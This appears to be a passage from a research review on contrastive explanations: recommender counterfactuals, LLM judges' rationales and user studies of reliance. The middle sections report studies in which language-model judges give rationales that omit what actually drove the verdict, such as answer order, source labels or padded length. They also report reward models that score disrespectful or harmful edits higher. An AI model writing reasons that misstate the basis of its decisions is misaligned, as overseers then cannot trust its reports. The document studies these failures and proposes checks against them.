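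The researchers compared each user's top recommendation with one chosen at random from those ranked second to tenth. They used two kinds of recommender. Matrix factorisation describes each user and each film by a short list of numbers and scores a film by how well the two lists match. A variational autoencoder compresses the user's whole history into a short code and uses that code to predict what else the user would like. The table gives the results on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings.

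| What decides the order of removal | Matrix factorisation: coverage | Items removed | Autoencoder: coverage | Items removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity of each film | 56% | 50 | 74% | 64 |
| Mask trained on single recommendations | 72% | 33 | 82% | 30 |
| Two single-item masks, combined afterwards | 65% | 31 | 82% | 30 |
| Mask trained on pairs | 80% | 24 | 92% | 21 |

Training the mask on pairs clearly helped. Combining two single-item masks after training did no better than using one, and for matrix factorisation it covered fewer users. The mask trained on pairs was also best on Yahoo Music ratings. On Pinterest data with the autoencoder, however, an older method did better, with 86% coverage against 78%.

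The averages leave out users whose order never reversed, so each row describes a somewhat different group. They also overstate the smallest removal that would work. The average MovieLens user in the study had about 95 ratings, so each step removed nine or ten films. A reversal that needed only three would be recorded as needing nine or ten. A smaller set might also exist among films that the mask ranked low. Varasteh and colleagues suggest checking this by trying every combination on a small dataset.

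In their example, the recommender ranks *Alien* above *Braveheart* for an invented user. Removing *Halloween*, *Forbidden Planet* and *Brazil* from the user's profile reverses their order. Other science fiction films in the profile, including *Apollo 13* and *War of the Worlds*, had much lower mask values. The three removed titles explain the recommendation better than "because you like science fiction" would, even though that explanation would have sounded right.

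### When popular items do the work

A reversal can be correct and still mean little to the user. When it depends on *Titanic* and *Star Wars*, the user learns that their recommendations would be different without their liking for films that nearly everybody likes. Varasteh and colleagues therefore trained another version of the mask on profiles without the most popular 15% of items, leaving the recommender unchanged.

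| Data and recommender | Coverage with all items | Without the most popular 15% |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, matrix factorisation | 81% | 56.3% |
| MovieLens, autoencoder | 93.3% | 81.1% |
| Yahoo Music, matrix factorisation | 87.3% | 24% |
| Yahoo Music, autoencoder | 80.5% | 26% |

The paper's main results give 81% rather than 87.3% for the unfiltered method on Yahoo Music with matrix factorisation, and the paper does not explain the difference. Filtering eliminates most of the coverage whichever figure is used. Yahoo users had only about 27 ratings each, so a profile without its popular songs may have had too little left to remove. Where a reversal was still possible, it required removing roughly a quarter of the profile, about the same share as without filtering.

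### Reversals that are impossible, too long or no use

For some pairs of items, no change to the user's profile will reverse the order. Varasteh and colleagues give the example of *Barbie* and *A Taste of Cherry*, an Iranian film that won the top prize at Cannes. A recommender trained on a general American audience may put *Barbie* first for almost any user. They suggest giving a general explanation in such cases, which here would be that *Barbie* is far more popular. The failed search also shows that the user's own tastes did not determine the order.

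Other reversals involve long lists of items, and few people would study 24 films to learn why one recommendation came above another. Varasteh and colleagues propose summaries such as "If you had not watched 25 Marvel action films". But if the full list contained 20 Marvel films and five romantic comedies, removing only the Marvel films might leave the order unchanged. The program should therefore test each summary before showing it, by removing exactly the items it describes and running the recommender again.

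A small change that would reverse the order can still be useless to someone who wants to act on it. *From Facts to Foils* (2025), on explanations for automated homes, discards changes that the user cannot make, such as a change in the weather, then looks for the smallest of the rest. A film recommender could follow the same rule by letting users exclude a title from their history. A user who put on *Halloween* for a party cannot undo the viewing but could tell the system to ignore it.

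It is not known whether people understand or want these explanations. Varasteh and colleagues measured only whether the order reversed and how many items it took. They planned a user study, but none seems to have appeared by early October 2026. The nearest evidence comes from *Counterfactually Evaluating Explanations in Recommender Systems* (Yao, Wang and Li, 2022), which scored an explanation by deleting the items it named from the training data, retraining the recommender and measuring how close the recommended item came to losing first place. In a study with 400 people, higher-scoring explanations tended to get better ratings. That is encouraging, but the participants judged explanations of single recommendations, and a good rating does not show that a reader understood why one item beat another.

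Restricting explanations to changes that users can make suits applicants and customers, but it would be a mistake in an audit. An applicant cannot change their age, yet an auditor needs to know whether a different age would have reversed the order. A program that discards every change outside the applicant's control cannot show this.

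## Getting usable reasons from a language model that ranks or judges

A scoring model needs features, such as marks or ratings, whereas a language model can read two whole grant proposals, pick the better one and write a paragraph explaining its choice. Researchers call a language model in this role a judge, and the reasons it writes for its verdict are its rationale. A rationale looks like an item-contrastive explanation because it is in plain words and usually mentions both items. But it may not be reliable, because the judge produces it in the same way as any other text.

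### Scoring one item or comparing two

Que, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Reliable and Explainable Offline Evaluation in Top-K Recommendation*, use a language model to judge one recommended item at a time. The model reads the user's history and the item, writes a sentence on whether the item suits the user, and then gives a score of 1 or 0. In one example, it rejected a men's jacket because the user had bought only women's jackets. The prompt tells the model to reject an item unless the evidence for it is undeniable, because language models tend to approve too much.

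Judging items separately takes little compute, and their order cannot affect the scores. But a score of 1 or 0 leaves many items tied, and each reason compares an item with the user's history instead of with another item. A reader who wants to know why one jacket ranks above another would have to work out the difference from two unconnected sentences.

A judge that sees two items together can answer that question directly, but this takes more computation. Fifty grant proposals form 1,225 pairs, and checking the effect of order requires judging each pair twice. The verdicts can also form cycles, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. A foundation could reduce the number of comparisons by scoring all 50 proposals separately and then comparing pairs only near the cutoff.

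Either kind of judge can work with or without written criteria. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked seven judges to choose between pairs of answers and told them only to prefer the more "accurate, complete, and reliable" one. The researchers left out a detailed rubric because it would have built their own views into the results. That makes sense in a study of how judges behave, but a foundation needs fixed criteria. Without them, a judge can favour low cost in one pair and ambition in the next, and each rationale will sound reasonable by itself.

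### Why a rationale is not a contribution

A computed contribution comes from the model's own arithmetic or from rerunning the model on altered records. A language model judge instead generates its rationale word by word, and nothing in that process guarantees that the rationale matches what determined the verdict.

If a model is asked for its reasons before its verdict, the reasons can influence the verdict, and there is some evidence that they do. Que and colleagues used their judge to rank several recommender systems and compared the results with fuller data on what users liked. When they removed the instruction to reason first, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.70 on one measure and from 0.86 to 0.64 on another. Writing reasons therefore changed the scores, apparently for the better, but this doesn't show that any particular sentence gives the true cause of a particular score.

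A judge's decision can also depend on something its rationale never mentions. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which a hint led language models to an answer but their written reasoning omitted the hint. If a judge favours whichever proposal comes first, its rationale will probably discuss the budget or staffing rather than the order.

### A test for specific reasons

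It is worth checking whether a rationale contains a reason before checking whether that reason is faithful. Li and colleagues wrote a test for this, which a separate language model applies after reading the question, both answers and the rationale.

The rationale passes if it names a specific, substantive defect in the rejected answer, such as a factual error, a logical flaw or missing key information. It also passes if it names a substantive strength of the chosen answer that the other lacks or has less of. It fails if it only calls one answer better, more accurate or more complete, or mentions only surface properties such as brevity, formatting or a confident tone.

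Suppose a foundation can fund one of two projects to improve children's reading. Proposal A would put tutors in 12 schools and compare reading scores there with scores in 12 schools without tutors. Proposal B would train teachers in 60 schools and ask them after a year whether reading had improved. Two judges choose A and give these rationales.

> Proposal A is the stronger application. It is more rigorous and better thought out, and it is more likely to have a lasting impact.

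> Proposal A will compare reading scores in schools with and without tutors. Proposal B will rely only on teachers' reports of whether reading has improved, so it could not show whether the training worked.

The first rationale fails because the reader has to guess whether "more rigorous" refers to the comparison schools, and because the same paragraph would fit almost any two proposals. The second passes because it names a strength of A and the matching weakness of B, and anyone can look up both.

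A rationale needs only one good reason to pass, though, so the second one passes without mentioning that B would reach five times as many schools. It would also pass if the judge had really chosen A for its length. The rule against surface properties suits factual questions better than, say, a writing prize, where brevity could be a proper reason.

### How often judges name the right reason

Li and colleagues publish no scores from this version of the test and have not checked it against human opinion. Their scores come from a stricter version in which the judge must find a known error. Given correct answers to 2,092 questions in fields such as medicine, law and mathematics, GPT-4o wrote a rival to each with one planted error. A rationale passes only if it names that error, and the test covers only cases in which the judge chose the correct answer.

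In a sample of 700 such rationales, 100 from each judge, 89% passed. Results were more mixed on 245 questions that at least one judge had got wrong, with pass rates ranging from 44% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 92% for Claude Haiku 4.5. But these samples were tiny. GPT-4o's 67% pass rate, for example, has a 95% confidence interval of 33% to 100%.

A judge can usually give the right reason when its verdict is correct, yet rarely reach a correct verdict. On the hard questions, GPT-4o mini named the error in 75% of its correct verdicts, but it gave both the right verdict and the right reason only about 20% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 86% and 77%.

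One person checked 120 of the pass-or-fail decisions and agreed with 110. In the other ten, the evaluating model had failed a rationale the person would have passed, most often when the planted error was an omission. The person could see the model's decisions while checking, which may have inflated the agreement.

Omissions also led the judges to wrong verdicts. The researchers built another 139 hard pairs without reference to the judges' mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate judge on these, at 76%. But when the flawed answer left out an essential condition, such as a group of patients who should not take a drug, it chose correctly only 37% of the time. Llama-3.3-70B, third from last overall, did best on omissions, at 57%. There were only 30 such pairs, so the exact figures mean little, but guessing would have scored about 50%. All seven judges are older models, and later ones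 may notice more omissions. A foundation still has reason to worry that a proposal that discloses a difficulty will lose to one that leaves it out, with a rationale praising the second for its clarity.

Li and colleagues also showed each of the 139 pairs in both orders and counted a judge as right only if it chose the correct answer both times. By that standard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 71% and GPT-4o mini 39%, compared with ordinary accuracies of 76% and 51%. The ordinary figures appear to average the two orders. If they do, swapping the answers reversed Claude Sonnet 4.5's verdict on about a tenth of the pairs and GPT-4o mini's on about a quarter.

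People also favour items near the top of a list. A model used as a judge produces a separate rationale for each order, so for a quarter of the pairs, GPT-4o mini's rationale would have supported one answer before the swap and the other after it. A reader who saw only one order would not have known this.

### When a label changes the verdict

A judge's choice should not depend on the order of the texts or the labels attached to them. Tapwal and colleagues tested the effect of labels by changing them while keeping the texts fixed. Five small open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each compared 1,000 pairs of summaries. In the main experiment, a single language model had written both summaries in each pair as paraphrases of each other, so neither was likely to be clearly better. Two people checked a sample of 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties.

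The labels named a summary's source as either a language model or an older kind of summarising program. The judges saw the pairs without labels, with labels, with the labels swapped, or with a badge that sounded credible but carried no information. The researchers also tried three prompts. One asked for a verdict and a brief explanation. Another told the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. The third, which they call Proof-Before-Preference, separates the work into stages:

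1. The judge writes notes on each summary under each criterion and quotes the passages that support them. It gives no verdict yet.
2. The notes are then final, and the judge scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion using only the notes.
3. The scores add up to a verdict, and the explanation may refer only to the notes.

The table gives the verdicts of one judge, Gemma-2-9B, as the number of ties, wins for summary 1 and wins for summary 2.

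| Prompt | No labels | Labels | Swapped labels | Irrelevant badge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict with brief explanation | 0 / 540 / 460 | 0 / 1,000 / 0 | 0 / 800 / 200 | 0 / 960 / 40 |
| Criteria first | 840 / 97 / 63 | 215 / 680 / 105 | 210 / 683 / 107 | 240 / 540 / 220 |
| Quoted evidence first | 937 / 34 / 29 | 925 / 39 / 36 | 923 / 39 / 38 | 928 / 39 / 33 |

With the simplest prompt, adding labels turned a nearly even split into 1,000 wins out of 1,000 for summary 1. If the judge favoured the language-model label, swapping the labels should have moved the wins to summary 2, but most stayed with summary 1. The paper describes this result in some places as following the misleading label and in others as moving away from it. The safest reading is that adding labels changed the verdicts, but it is unclear which label helped.

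In another check, however, the two texts were identical and only the labels differed, and the judges called at least 976 of 1,000 pairs ties. The paper does not name the prompt for this check. Perhaps labels matter only when the texts differ enough to give the judge something to write about.

Adding labels changed the explanations even when the verdict stayed the same. Tapwal and colleagues compared a judge's explanations with and without labels and found an average distance of about 0.75 to 0.81, where 0 means identical and 1 means opposite. That is implausibly large for two comments on the same summaries, so the exact figure deserves some doubt. They also measured how often an explanation's wording leaned towards the label it was supposed to favour. This happened in about 43% of cases for Mistral-7B and 25% to 35% for Llama-3.1-8B, but in no more than about 10% for the other three models.

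In a further test, the researchers padded one summary with redundant text. With the simplest prompt, this shifted 4% to 11% of verdicts towards the padded summary, and 30% to 55% of the explanations reflected the padding, for example by treating length as detail. "Summary 1 gives more detail" sounds like a substantive strength, so a careless check for specificity would accept it.

Listing criteria in the prompt made the effect of padding worse. Padding then changed 9% to 14% of verdicts, perhaps because length could count as "completeness". Under the evidence-first prompt, it changed 2% or fewer. When the researchers showed the judges swapped labels and then corrected them, the judges changed 5% to 22% of their verdicts under the evidence-first prompt, compared with 76% to 85% under the simplest prompt.

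However, the evidence-first prompt's good results may overstate how well it judges. It mostly produced ties, which was the right answer for these pairs, but a judge that called every pair a tie would have been even less sensitive to labels. The experiment with near-identical texts cannot show whether the prompt still finds the better text when there is one. Tapwal and colleagues also give no confidence intervals and tested only summaries.

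### Checking reasons against influential words

Quoting a passage shows that it exists, but not that it affected the verdict. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) presents CLoVE, a method that tries to identify which words influenced the verdict of a judge that classifies text as harmful or harmless. In the paper's example, a judge wrongly flagged the question "How do I cut off the heads of some fish I am cooking?" as harmful.

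1. A separate language model proposes concepts that would support each possible verdict. For "harmful", these include cutting off heads and distressing imagery. For "harmless", they include a culinary context and a genuine inquiry.
2. A word-based method finds the words that influenced the judge. Gajcin and colleagues use LIME, which hides words at random, reruns the judge and estimates each word's effect. Here "cut off" pushed towards harmful, while "fish" and "cooking" pushed towards harmless.
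3. Another language model checks each concept against the influential words for the same verdict and drops any concept that they do not support.
4. The concepts that remain go into a fixed form, which here reads: harmful BECAUSE of cutting off heads and distressing imagery, DESPITE the culinary context and genuine inquiry.

The DESPITE half makes this an evaluative explanation. It is also the half that helps whoever wrote the judge's instructions, because it points to the missing exception for cooking. The same form would suit a choice between two items, with "A is better" and "B is better" as the possible verdicts. For the reading projects, the explanation might be that A ranks higher BECAUSE it will measure its effect against comparison schools, DESPITE B reaching five times as many. Gajcin and colleagues did not test this form on rankings.

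The check in the third step is too weak to show that the concepts are "causally sufficient to flip the outcome", as the paper describes them, because the method never removes a concept and reruns the judge. It shows only that certain words mattered and that another model matched a concept to them. "Cut off" might have influenced the judge through its use in threats, with no connection to heads. The concept "genuine inquiry" also passed the check, though it is hard to see how "fish" and "cooking" support it.

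The published results are for a second method, GloVE, which merges many of these explanations into general rules for predicting a judge's verdicts. On seven datasets, the rules matched the verdicts of the judge Granite Guardian on 71% to 98% of texts, and those of Llama Guard on 57% to 97%. An older method that builds its rules from single words matched Granite Guardian's verdicts less often than GloVE on six datasets and equally often on the other. It matched Llama Guard's verdicts more often than GloVE on five of the seven. GloVE had a much better F1 score, which penalises rules that miss most of the texts a judge flags, on three datasets.

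The rules did not help people much. Eighteen employees of the researchers' company tried to predict a judge's verdicts on ten prompts. Those who saw GloVE's rules were right 60% of the time, and those who saw the older method's rules were right 58% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

### Editing the answers instead of asking for reasons

Changing the items can show what moves a verdict without relying on the model's rationale. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) does this for reward models. A reward model is usually a language model adapted to give each answer a single score, and developers use it to train other language models towards answers that people prefer. A score has no clear meaning on its own, so the researchers explain why one answer scored higher than another.

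The method starts from a list of 15 attributes, including helpfulness, harmlessness, correctness, clarity and verbosity. For each attribute, GPT-4o picks out the relevant words in the answers, then rewrites the winning answer to be worse on that attribute or the losing answer to be better, changing as little as possible outside those words. The reward model scores every edited version. An edit that reverses the order is a counterfactual, and one that leaves the order the same is a semifactual, meaning that the model would have ranked the answers this way even with that change.

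In one illustration, someone asks how to pass a chemistry exam. The winning answer is "Revise bonding types and practise with a friend", and the losing one suggests maybe reading a book. Changing "bonding types" to "some things" makes the winning answer less helpful and lowers its score, but it still wins. Changing "practise with" to "copy from" turns it into advice to cheat, and it loses.

This shows that the model is sensitive to cheating, but it does not explain the original order, because neither original answer recommended cheating. The vaguer version is more relevant because the original answers differed in specificity, and making the winner vaguer was not enough by itself to lower its rank.

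The researchers tested the method on 150 pairs from each of three datasets. The table shows how often at least one edit reversed the order.

| Dataset | By worsening the winner | By improving the loser | Both | Both, with random rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 76% | 85% | 69% | 22% |
| Requests for help | 81% | 98% | 80% | 21% |
| Longer answers | 83% | 39% | 33% | 4% |

Edits aimed at an attribute worked clearly better than random rewrites from GPT-4o. Answers of around 800 words were harder to improve enough to win, presumably because a small edit changes little in a long text.

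Some evidence also suggests that the reversals reflect what a model has learned. The researchers compared three reward models, one of which had been trained on the dataset of harmful requests. On that dataset, this model reacted most to edits that made the winning answer more harmful or less sensitive, and its pattern differed from the other two models' patterns.

The edits revealed effects on the scores that would be unlikely to appear in a rationale. For a pair of answers about betting on dog fights, the same model correctly scored the cautious answer higher. Making that answer disrespectful to the user raised its score further. Adding tips on spotting a winning dog raised the harmful answer's score, in one case enough to beat the cautious answer. Two larger models, with 8 billion parameters, also rewarded disrespectful edits.

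Models can also agree on a verdict for different reasons, which the ranking alone doesn't show. In another pair, one answer declined to reveal who owned a phone number and the other tried to find out. Two reward models scored the refusal higher. For the first, all five of the most damaging edits reversed the order, including edits to the refusal's relevance and assertiveness. For the second, only edits to sensitivity and informativeness did. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the second model had the more trustworthy basis for its preference.

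The method tests only the attributes someone has chosen, so it misses any influence not on the list, such as the dialect an answer uses. An edit meant to change one attribute can also change others. For example, an edit that makes an answer less appropriate may also make it less clear. For some pairs, no edit reverses the ranking.

### A convincing reason can still be false

A judge's rationales can get facts wrong. Three people rated 400 rationales from the recommendation judge that Que and colleagues built, and found the cited evidence in the user's history for about 82% of those on videos and 83% of those on clothes. For videos that the judge had rejected, the figure was only 75%. The paper calls this measure faithfulness, but it covers only whether the evidence exists, not whether it affected the score.

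Readers are not good at catching such errors. Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, had a language model explain film recommendations in 18 ways. Some prompts included the path by which the recommender had connected the user to the film, and others included nothing about how the recommender worked. Fourteen language models then rated the explanations, and 216 people rated a subset.

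The models ranked the explanations in a moderately similar order to people, but their ratings agreed poorly with people's ratings. Neither people nor models reliably noticed nonfactual content. So a foundation cannot settle whether a judge's reasons are true by asking a second judge or a staff member whether they sound right. Wardatzky and colleagues recommend a separate check for factual accuracy.

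### A procedure for getting and checking reasons

The foundation choosing between the reading projects could combine these methods in five steps. Each step catches a problem that the others can miss.

1. Fix the criteria before the judge reads anything, and remove information that should not count. The foundation might list quality of evidence, number of children reached and cost, and take out the applicants' names and institutions. Criteria determine what the judge writes about, but they do not guarantee that nothing else moves the verdict. In the padding experiment, judges with criteria were more easily swayed than judges without them.

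2. Ask for the best reasons for each proposal before asking for a verdict. This should bring out B's 60 schools as well as A's comparison group. Any reason that fails the item-specificity test can go. What remains may still be one-sided in substance, because a language model can write a reason for anything on request, and two lists of equal length do not mean that the proposals are close.

3. Require a quoted passage for every reason. A simple program can check that the words appear in the proposal, and a person can check that they support the claim. If the judge claims that something is missing, there is nothing to quote, so someone has to search the whole proposal. This step won't catch an omission that the judge never noticed, and a genuine quotation may have had no influence on the verdict.

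4. Swap the order and run the judge again. If the verdict changes, the foundation should treat the proposals as tied and let a person decide. If the verdict stays the same but the main reasons change, the verdict may be sound, but neither set of reasons is a safe account of it. Swapping does nothing about a bias that works equally in both orders, such as a preference for longer proposals.

5. Edit the feature that the judge cited and see whether the verdict moves. Here the foundation could replace A's comparison schools with a survey of teachers like B's, keep the length about the same, and run both orders again. It should also make an edit of similar size to a passage the judge did not cite. If only the first edit reverses the verdict, there is good evidence that the comparison schools mattered.

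Only the last step directly tests whether a stated reason affected the verdict. If A still wins after the edit, the comparison schools may have had no influence, or they may have helped even though A's other strengths were enough to win without them. A verdict of "A" or "B" cannot distinguish these cases, but the foundation can do so with a numerical score or, if the supplier makes it available, the probability that the model assigns to each verdict. Otherwise, the foundation can edit several cited features together.

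Editing also tests only the features someone thinks to change. If A won because its prose resembled that of successful proposals the model had seen, the model would not cite that as a reason, and the foundation would have no cited passage to edit.

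## Testing whether the explanations improve decisions

A faithful explanation can still leave a hiring manager no better at choosing applicants. To find out whether it helps, researchers have to watch people decide with and without it. Their experiments measure four things that are easy to confuse:

- liking: whether people find the explanation clear, useful or reassuring
- understanding: whether they know how the system works, for example well enough to predict how it would order two new applicants
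- appropriate reliance: whether they follow the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong
- deciding better: whether they make more good choices than they would have made without the explanation

An explanation can do well on one of these and badly on another. In *Fuzzy synthetic method for evaluating explanations in recommender systems* (2024), people rated one style of explanation as the most efficient, effective and persuasive, but three other styles did better on measures of their behaviour. Reducing over-reliance doesn't necessarily improve decisions either. A manager who grows suspicious of a system will reject more of its mistakes but also more of its good suggestions. Which effect is larger depends on how often the system is wrong.

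### Giving credit for justified doubt

A good decision aid should make people confident when they are right and doubtful when they are wrong. Counting right answers doesn't measure this, so several experiments use the Brier score. A person states the probability that something is true, and the score is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the thing is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. If a manager says there is an 80% chance that Anna would do the job better than Ben, the score is 0.04 if she would and 0.64 if she wouldn't.

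- If Anna would do better, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
- If Ben would do better, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

Lower scores are better, and researchers average them over many judgements. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

### Evidence about house prices

Miller proposed but did not test evaluative AI, which gives evidence for and against each option instead of a recommendation. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) ran what they believe was the first controlled comparison of this approach with more common kinds of decision support. They asked 302 people online to judge whether each of 12 American houses had a low, medium or high price. Participants saw six features of each house, such as its age, location and construction quality, and divided 100 points among the three price levels according to how likely each seemed.

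The evidence came from a simple statistical model. For each feature, the model compares how common its value is among houses at one price with how common it is among other houses. If half of the high-priced houses had a fireplace and only a quarter of the rest did, a fireplace would count as evidence for a high price. The weight of that evidence is the logarithm of the ratio of the two proportions, here log 2, and a negative weight counts against the price.

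One group saw the price the AI recommended and the evidence about that price. A second group saw the same evidence but not the recommendation. The third saw the evidence about all three prices, also without a recommendation.

| | Recommendation and its evidence | Its evidence only | Evidence on all prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Over-reliance | 74% | 54% | 53% |
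| Under-reliance | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Time for the whole task | 17.9 min | 18.6 min | 18.1 min |

People with evidence on every price had significantly better Brier scores than either of the other groups and took no longer. Over-reliance fell by about 20 points both in this group and in the group that saw evidence about only one price. Hiding the recommendation therefore seems to have reduced over-reliance, while evidence on every price limited the harm from hiding it. Castelnovo and colleagues propose ranked lists that give reasons on both sides but leave the order visible. This experiment did not test a comparable design, because no group saw both a recommendation and the evidence on every price.

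The researchers chose the 12 houses so that the AI was wrong about six of them. People benefit from ignoring an AI that is wrong so often. Participants also earned a bonus for nine or more right answers, which they couldn't get by always following the AI.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how people would do with a better AI. The paper's formula for over-reliance counts every wrong answer given when the AI was wrong. By this formula, people with evidence on all prices got 61% of answers right, compared with 54% for people with a recommendation. The paper's wording, however, counts only wrong answers that matched the AI's, which would probably make the lead smaller because some people would have swapped one wrong price for another. If both groups kept the same habits, the lead would disappear with an AI that was right about 76% of the time. With an AI that was right 90% of the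 time, people with a recommendation would do better, by 77% to 73%.

The Brier scores also need careful interpretation, because Le and colleagues applied the formula to people's confidence in their own answers. Someone who thought all three prices equally likely and guessed right a third of the time would score about 0.22, better than every group's average. Participants seem to have been overconfident, and evidence on all prices may have improved their scores partly by lowering their confidence.

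In a second study, 95 other people did the same task and explained each choice. Those with evidence on all prices cited it more often, and some noticed that it supported two prices about equally. But evidence can also mislead. For one house, everything favoured a medium price and the evidence against a high price was strong. Every participant chose medium, but the correct answer was high.

### Evidence about incomes

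Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no such benefit. He gave 375 people in Germany 20 facts, including age, education and hours of work, about each of four real people. Participants estimated the probability that each person earned more than the median income. Kornowicz offered them up to £6 for accurate estimates, on top of a fixed £3, because Miller had recommended his approach for decisions with something at stake.

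The AI was a logistic regression, and the evidence for and against a high income came from Shapley values. After a pretest in which people struggled with bar charts, Kornowicz added a written version of the evidence. Unlike the house-price experiment, his included a group with no AI and a group that saw only the AI's recommendation.

| Group | People | Brier score | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|
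| No AI | 62 | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 77 | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only | 64 | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 81 | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request | 91 | 0.230 | 52 |

Brier scores did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.154), but completion times did. All three groups with evidence took longer than people working alone, although they did not report a heavier mental workload.

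The evidence-on-request group came closest to Miller's proposal, because its members chose which side's evidence to look at and when. Only 63% of them opened the evidence in every round. Afterwards, 55% of this group mentioned at least one specific fact that had guided them, compared with 92% of the people who had worked alone. Kornowicz suggests that people with any form of AI support may have left some of the thinking to the AI.

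### Why the two experiments disagree

The AI's accuracy is the most likely reason. In the income experiment, each participant's four individuals came from a set of 20, and the model was right about 15 of the 20, or 75%. The advantage in the house-price experiment would disappear at almost exactly that accuracy. People working alone also did nearly as well as this AI, which scored 0.178, so even using its estimates perfectly would have helped them little.

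Making people ask for evidence may also have mattered, but less than it first appears. People who never opened the evidence should have done about as well as those without AI, yet the evidence-on-request group did worse on average. This could be due to chance, because scores based on four cases per person are noisy. The comparison that best matches the house-price experiment is between people who saw evidence by default and people who saw it with a recommendation. These groups scored 0.185 and 0.201, respectively, a difference in the same direction as before but not significant.

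The tasks also differed. The income task had only two possible answers, so evidence for a high income was also evidence against a low one, and there were no separate options to explore. The house-price task had three options and only six features. A manager comparing several applicants on many features has a harder task than the participants in either experiment.

Together, the results suggest that evidence without a recommendation protects people from an AI that is often wrong but helps little when the AI is fairly good. Kornowicz designed his study to detect medium-sized effects, so it could have missed a small benefit.

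### Experiments closer to hiring

Neither experiment involved a ranking. *Explained, yet misunderstood* (2025) comes closer to the manager's situation, with an experiment in which 410 human resources managers in Germany compared versions of a dashboard based on a real tool for ranking applicants. One version was plain, and the others added the most important features, counterfactual explanations or a summary of the model's criteria. The researchers examined separately how managers perceived the tool and how well they understood it, but neither result would show whether a manager interviewed better applicants.

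Field data can come closer to showing whether explanations improve decisions. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared the effects of human and AI involvement on fairness at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Recruiters there assess candidates that an algorithm recommends for a job, and can then search for more. An employer could test explanations in the same process by changing the reasons shown beside the recommended candidates and recording whom recruiters contact.

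### What the 2026 studies add

Winikoff's study of software agents also measured trust and included a group that read no explanation. On a five-point scale, median trust in the two agents, a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, was 3.5 to 3.7 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 to 3.2 with full ones. Without any explanation, it was 3.3 to 3.5, which was not significantly different from trust with either kind of explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who read a full explanation were less sure that the agent had acted correctly than people who read none.

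Short, contrastive explanations scored better than long ones in these ratings. But participants made no decisions, and the agents they rated deserved trust. An explanation that raises trust in a sound system might also raise trust in a faulty one, which would be harmful.

Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, asked participants to make decisions, but tested only four people, all experienced ship's officers. Each officer watched four simulated encounters between ships and accepted or declined the route that a collision avoidance system proposed. The screen compared this route with the original course and with one alternative. For each comparison, it showed the one objective on which the proposed route had the largest advantage, such as distance from other ships.

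The officers generally rated the explanations as useful for understanding the system. They were less sure that the explanations gave them enough information to decide, and their answers suggested that the explanations added to their mental work. One officer ignored the explanations in the simplest encounter because he could see the reason from the route itself. Another thought the explanations could save time when several ships were involved.

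In one encounter with two oncoming ships, three of the four officers declined the proposal and wanted instead to contact the other ships and agree on a manoeuvre that would break the usual rules. The system's explanation could not help them judge that plan, because the system could not negotiate. The study had no comparison group and did not score the decisions as right or wrong. Jose and colleagues also warn that the officers may have liked the explanations partly because they were new.

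*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that the same kind of support can help in one task and fail in another. In its first study, 27 people solved visual puzzles in three stages: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation of that answer. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% with the AI's answer, then stayed at 49% with the explanation. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the answer, but rose from 3.6 to 3.8 out of 5 with the explanation, even though their accuracy had not improved.

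In two larger studies, a separate group of 20 people used each form of support, with an AI that was right in 60% of cases. One study used the same kind of visual puzzle, and the other used verbal reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. Error recovery is the share of the AI's mistakes that people replaced with the right answer.

| Support | Puzzles: accuracy | Puzzles: error recovery | Verbal questions: accuracy | Verbal questions: error recovery |
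|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer with language model's explanation | 57% | 16% | 72.5% | 48% |
| AI's answer with probability of each option | 60.5% | 38% | 47% | 35% |

In the puzzle study, people working alone got 25% right. The four groups with AI support got 53.5% to 60.5% right, with no significant differences in accuracy between them. (The 57% in the table is derived from how often that group accepted the AI's right answers and corrected its wrong ones.) In the verbal study, people given explanations from a language model got 72.5% right, compared with 48.5% for those given only the AI's answer and 55.5% for those given explanations written by experts. Only the group with the language model's explanations was more accurate than the AI itself.

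A likely reason is that readers can check a verbal argument against the question more easily than they can check a description of a visual pattern. If so, an explanation of a ranking should help most when it cites things the manager can look up in the application. This is a conjecture, because none of these studies asked participants to rank anything. The groups were also small, and in the puzzle study different forms of support came from different AI models, which may have made different mistakes.

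In *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026) report something similar from a Norwegian hospital. For 18 months they followed the developers of a system that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. Three clinicians tried it on nine infants, and a researcher spent 73 hours observing them. The clinicians saw each prediction only after they had decided on further treatment.

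The clinicians could not say what explanations they needed when asked. The developers found out by watching the three clinicians settle a disagreement by replaying ten seconds of video until they all saw the same movement. The developers then added a graph of the predicted risk for every five seconds of video, so that the clinicians could go straight to the moments that had raised the estimate and judge the infant's movements themselves. The clinicians preferred this graph to an account of how the model worked, even though the graph did not show what the model had detected.

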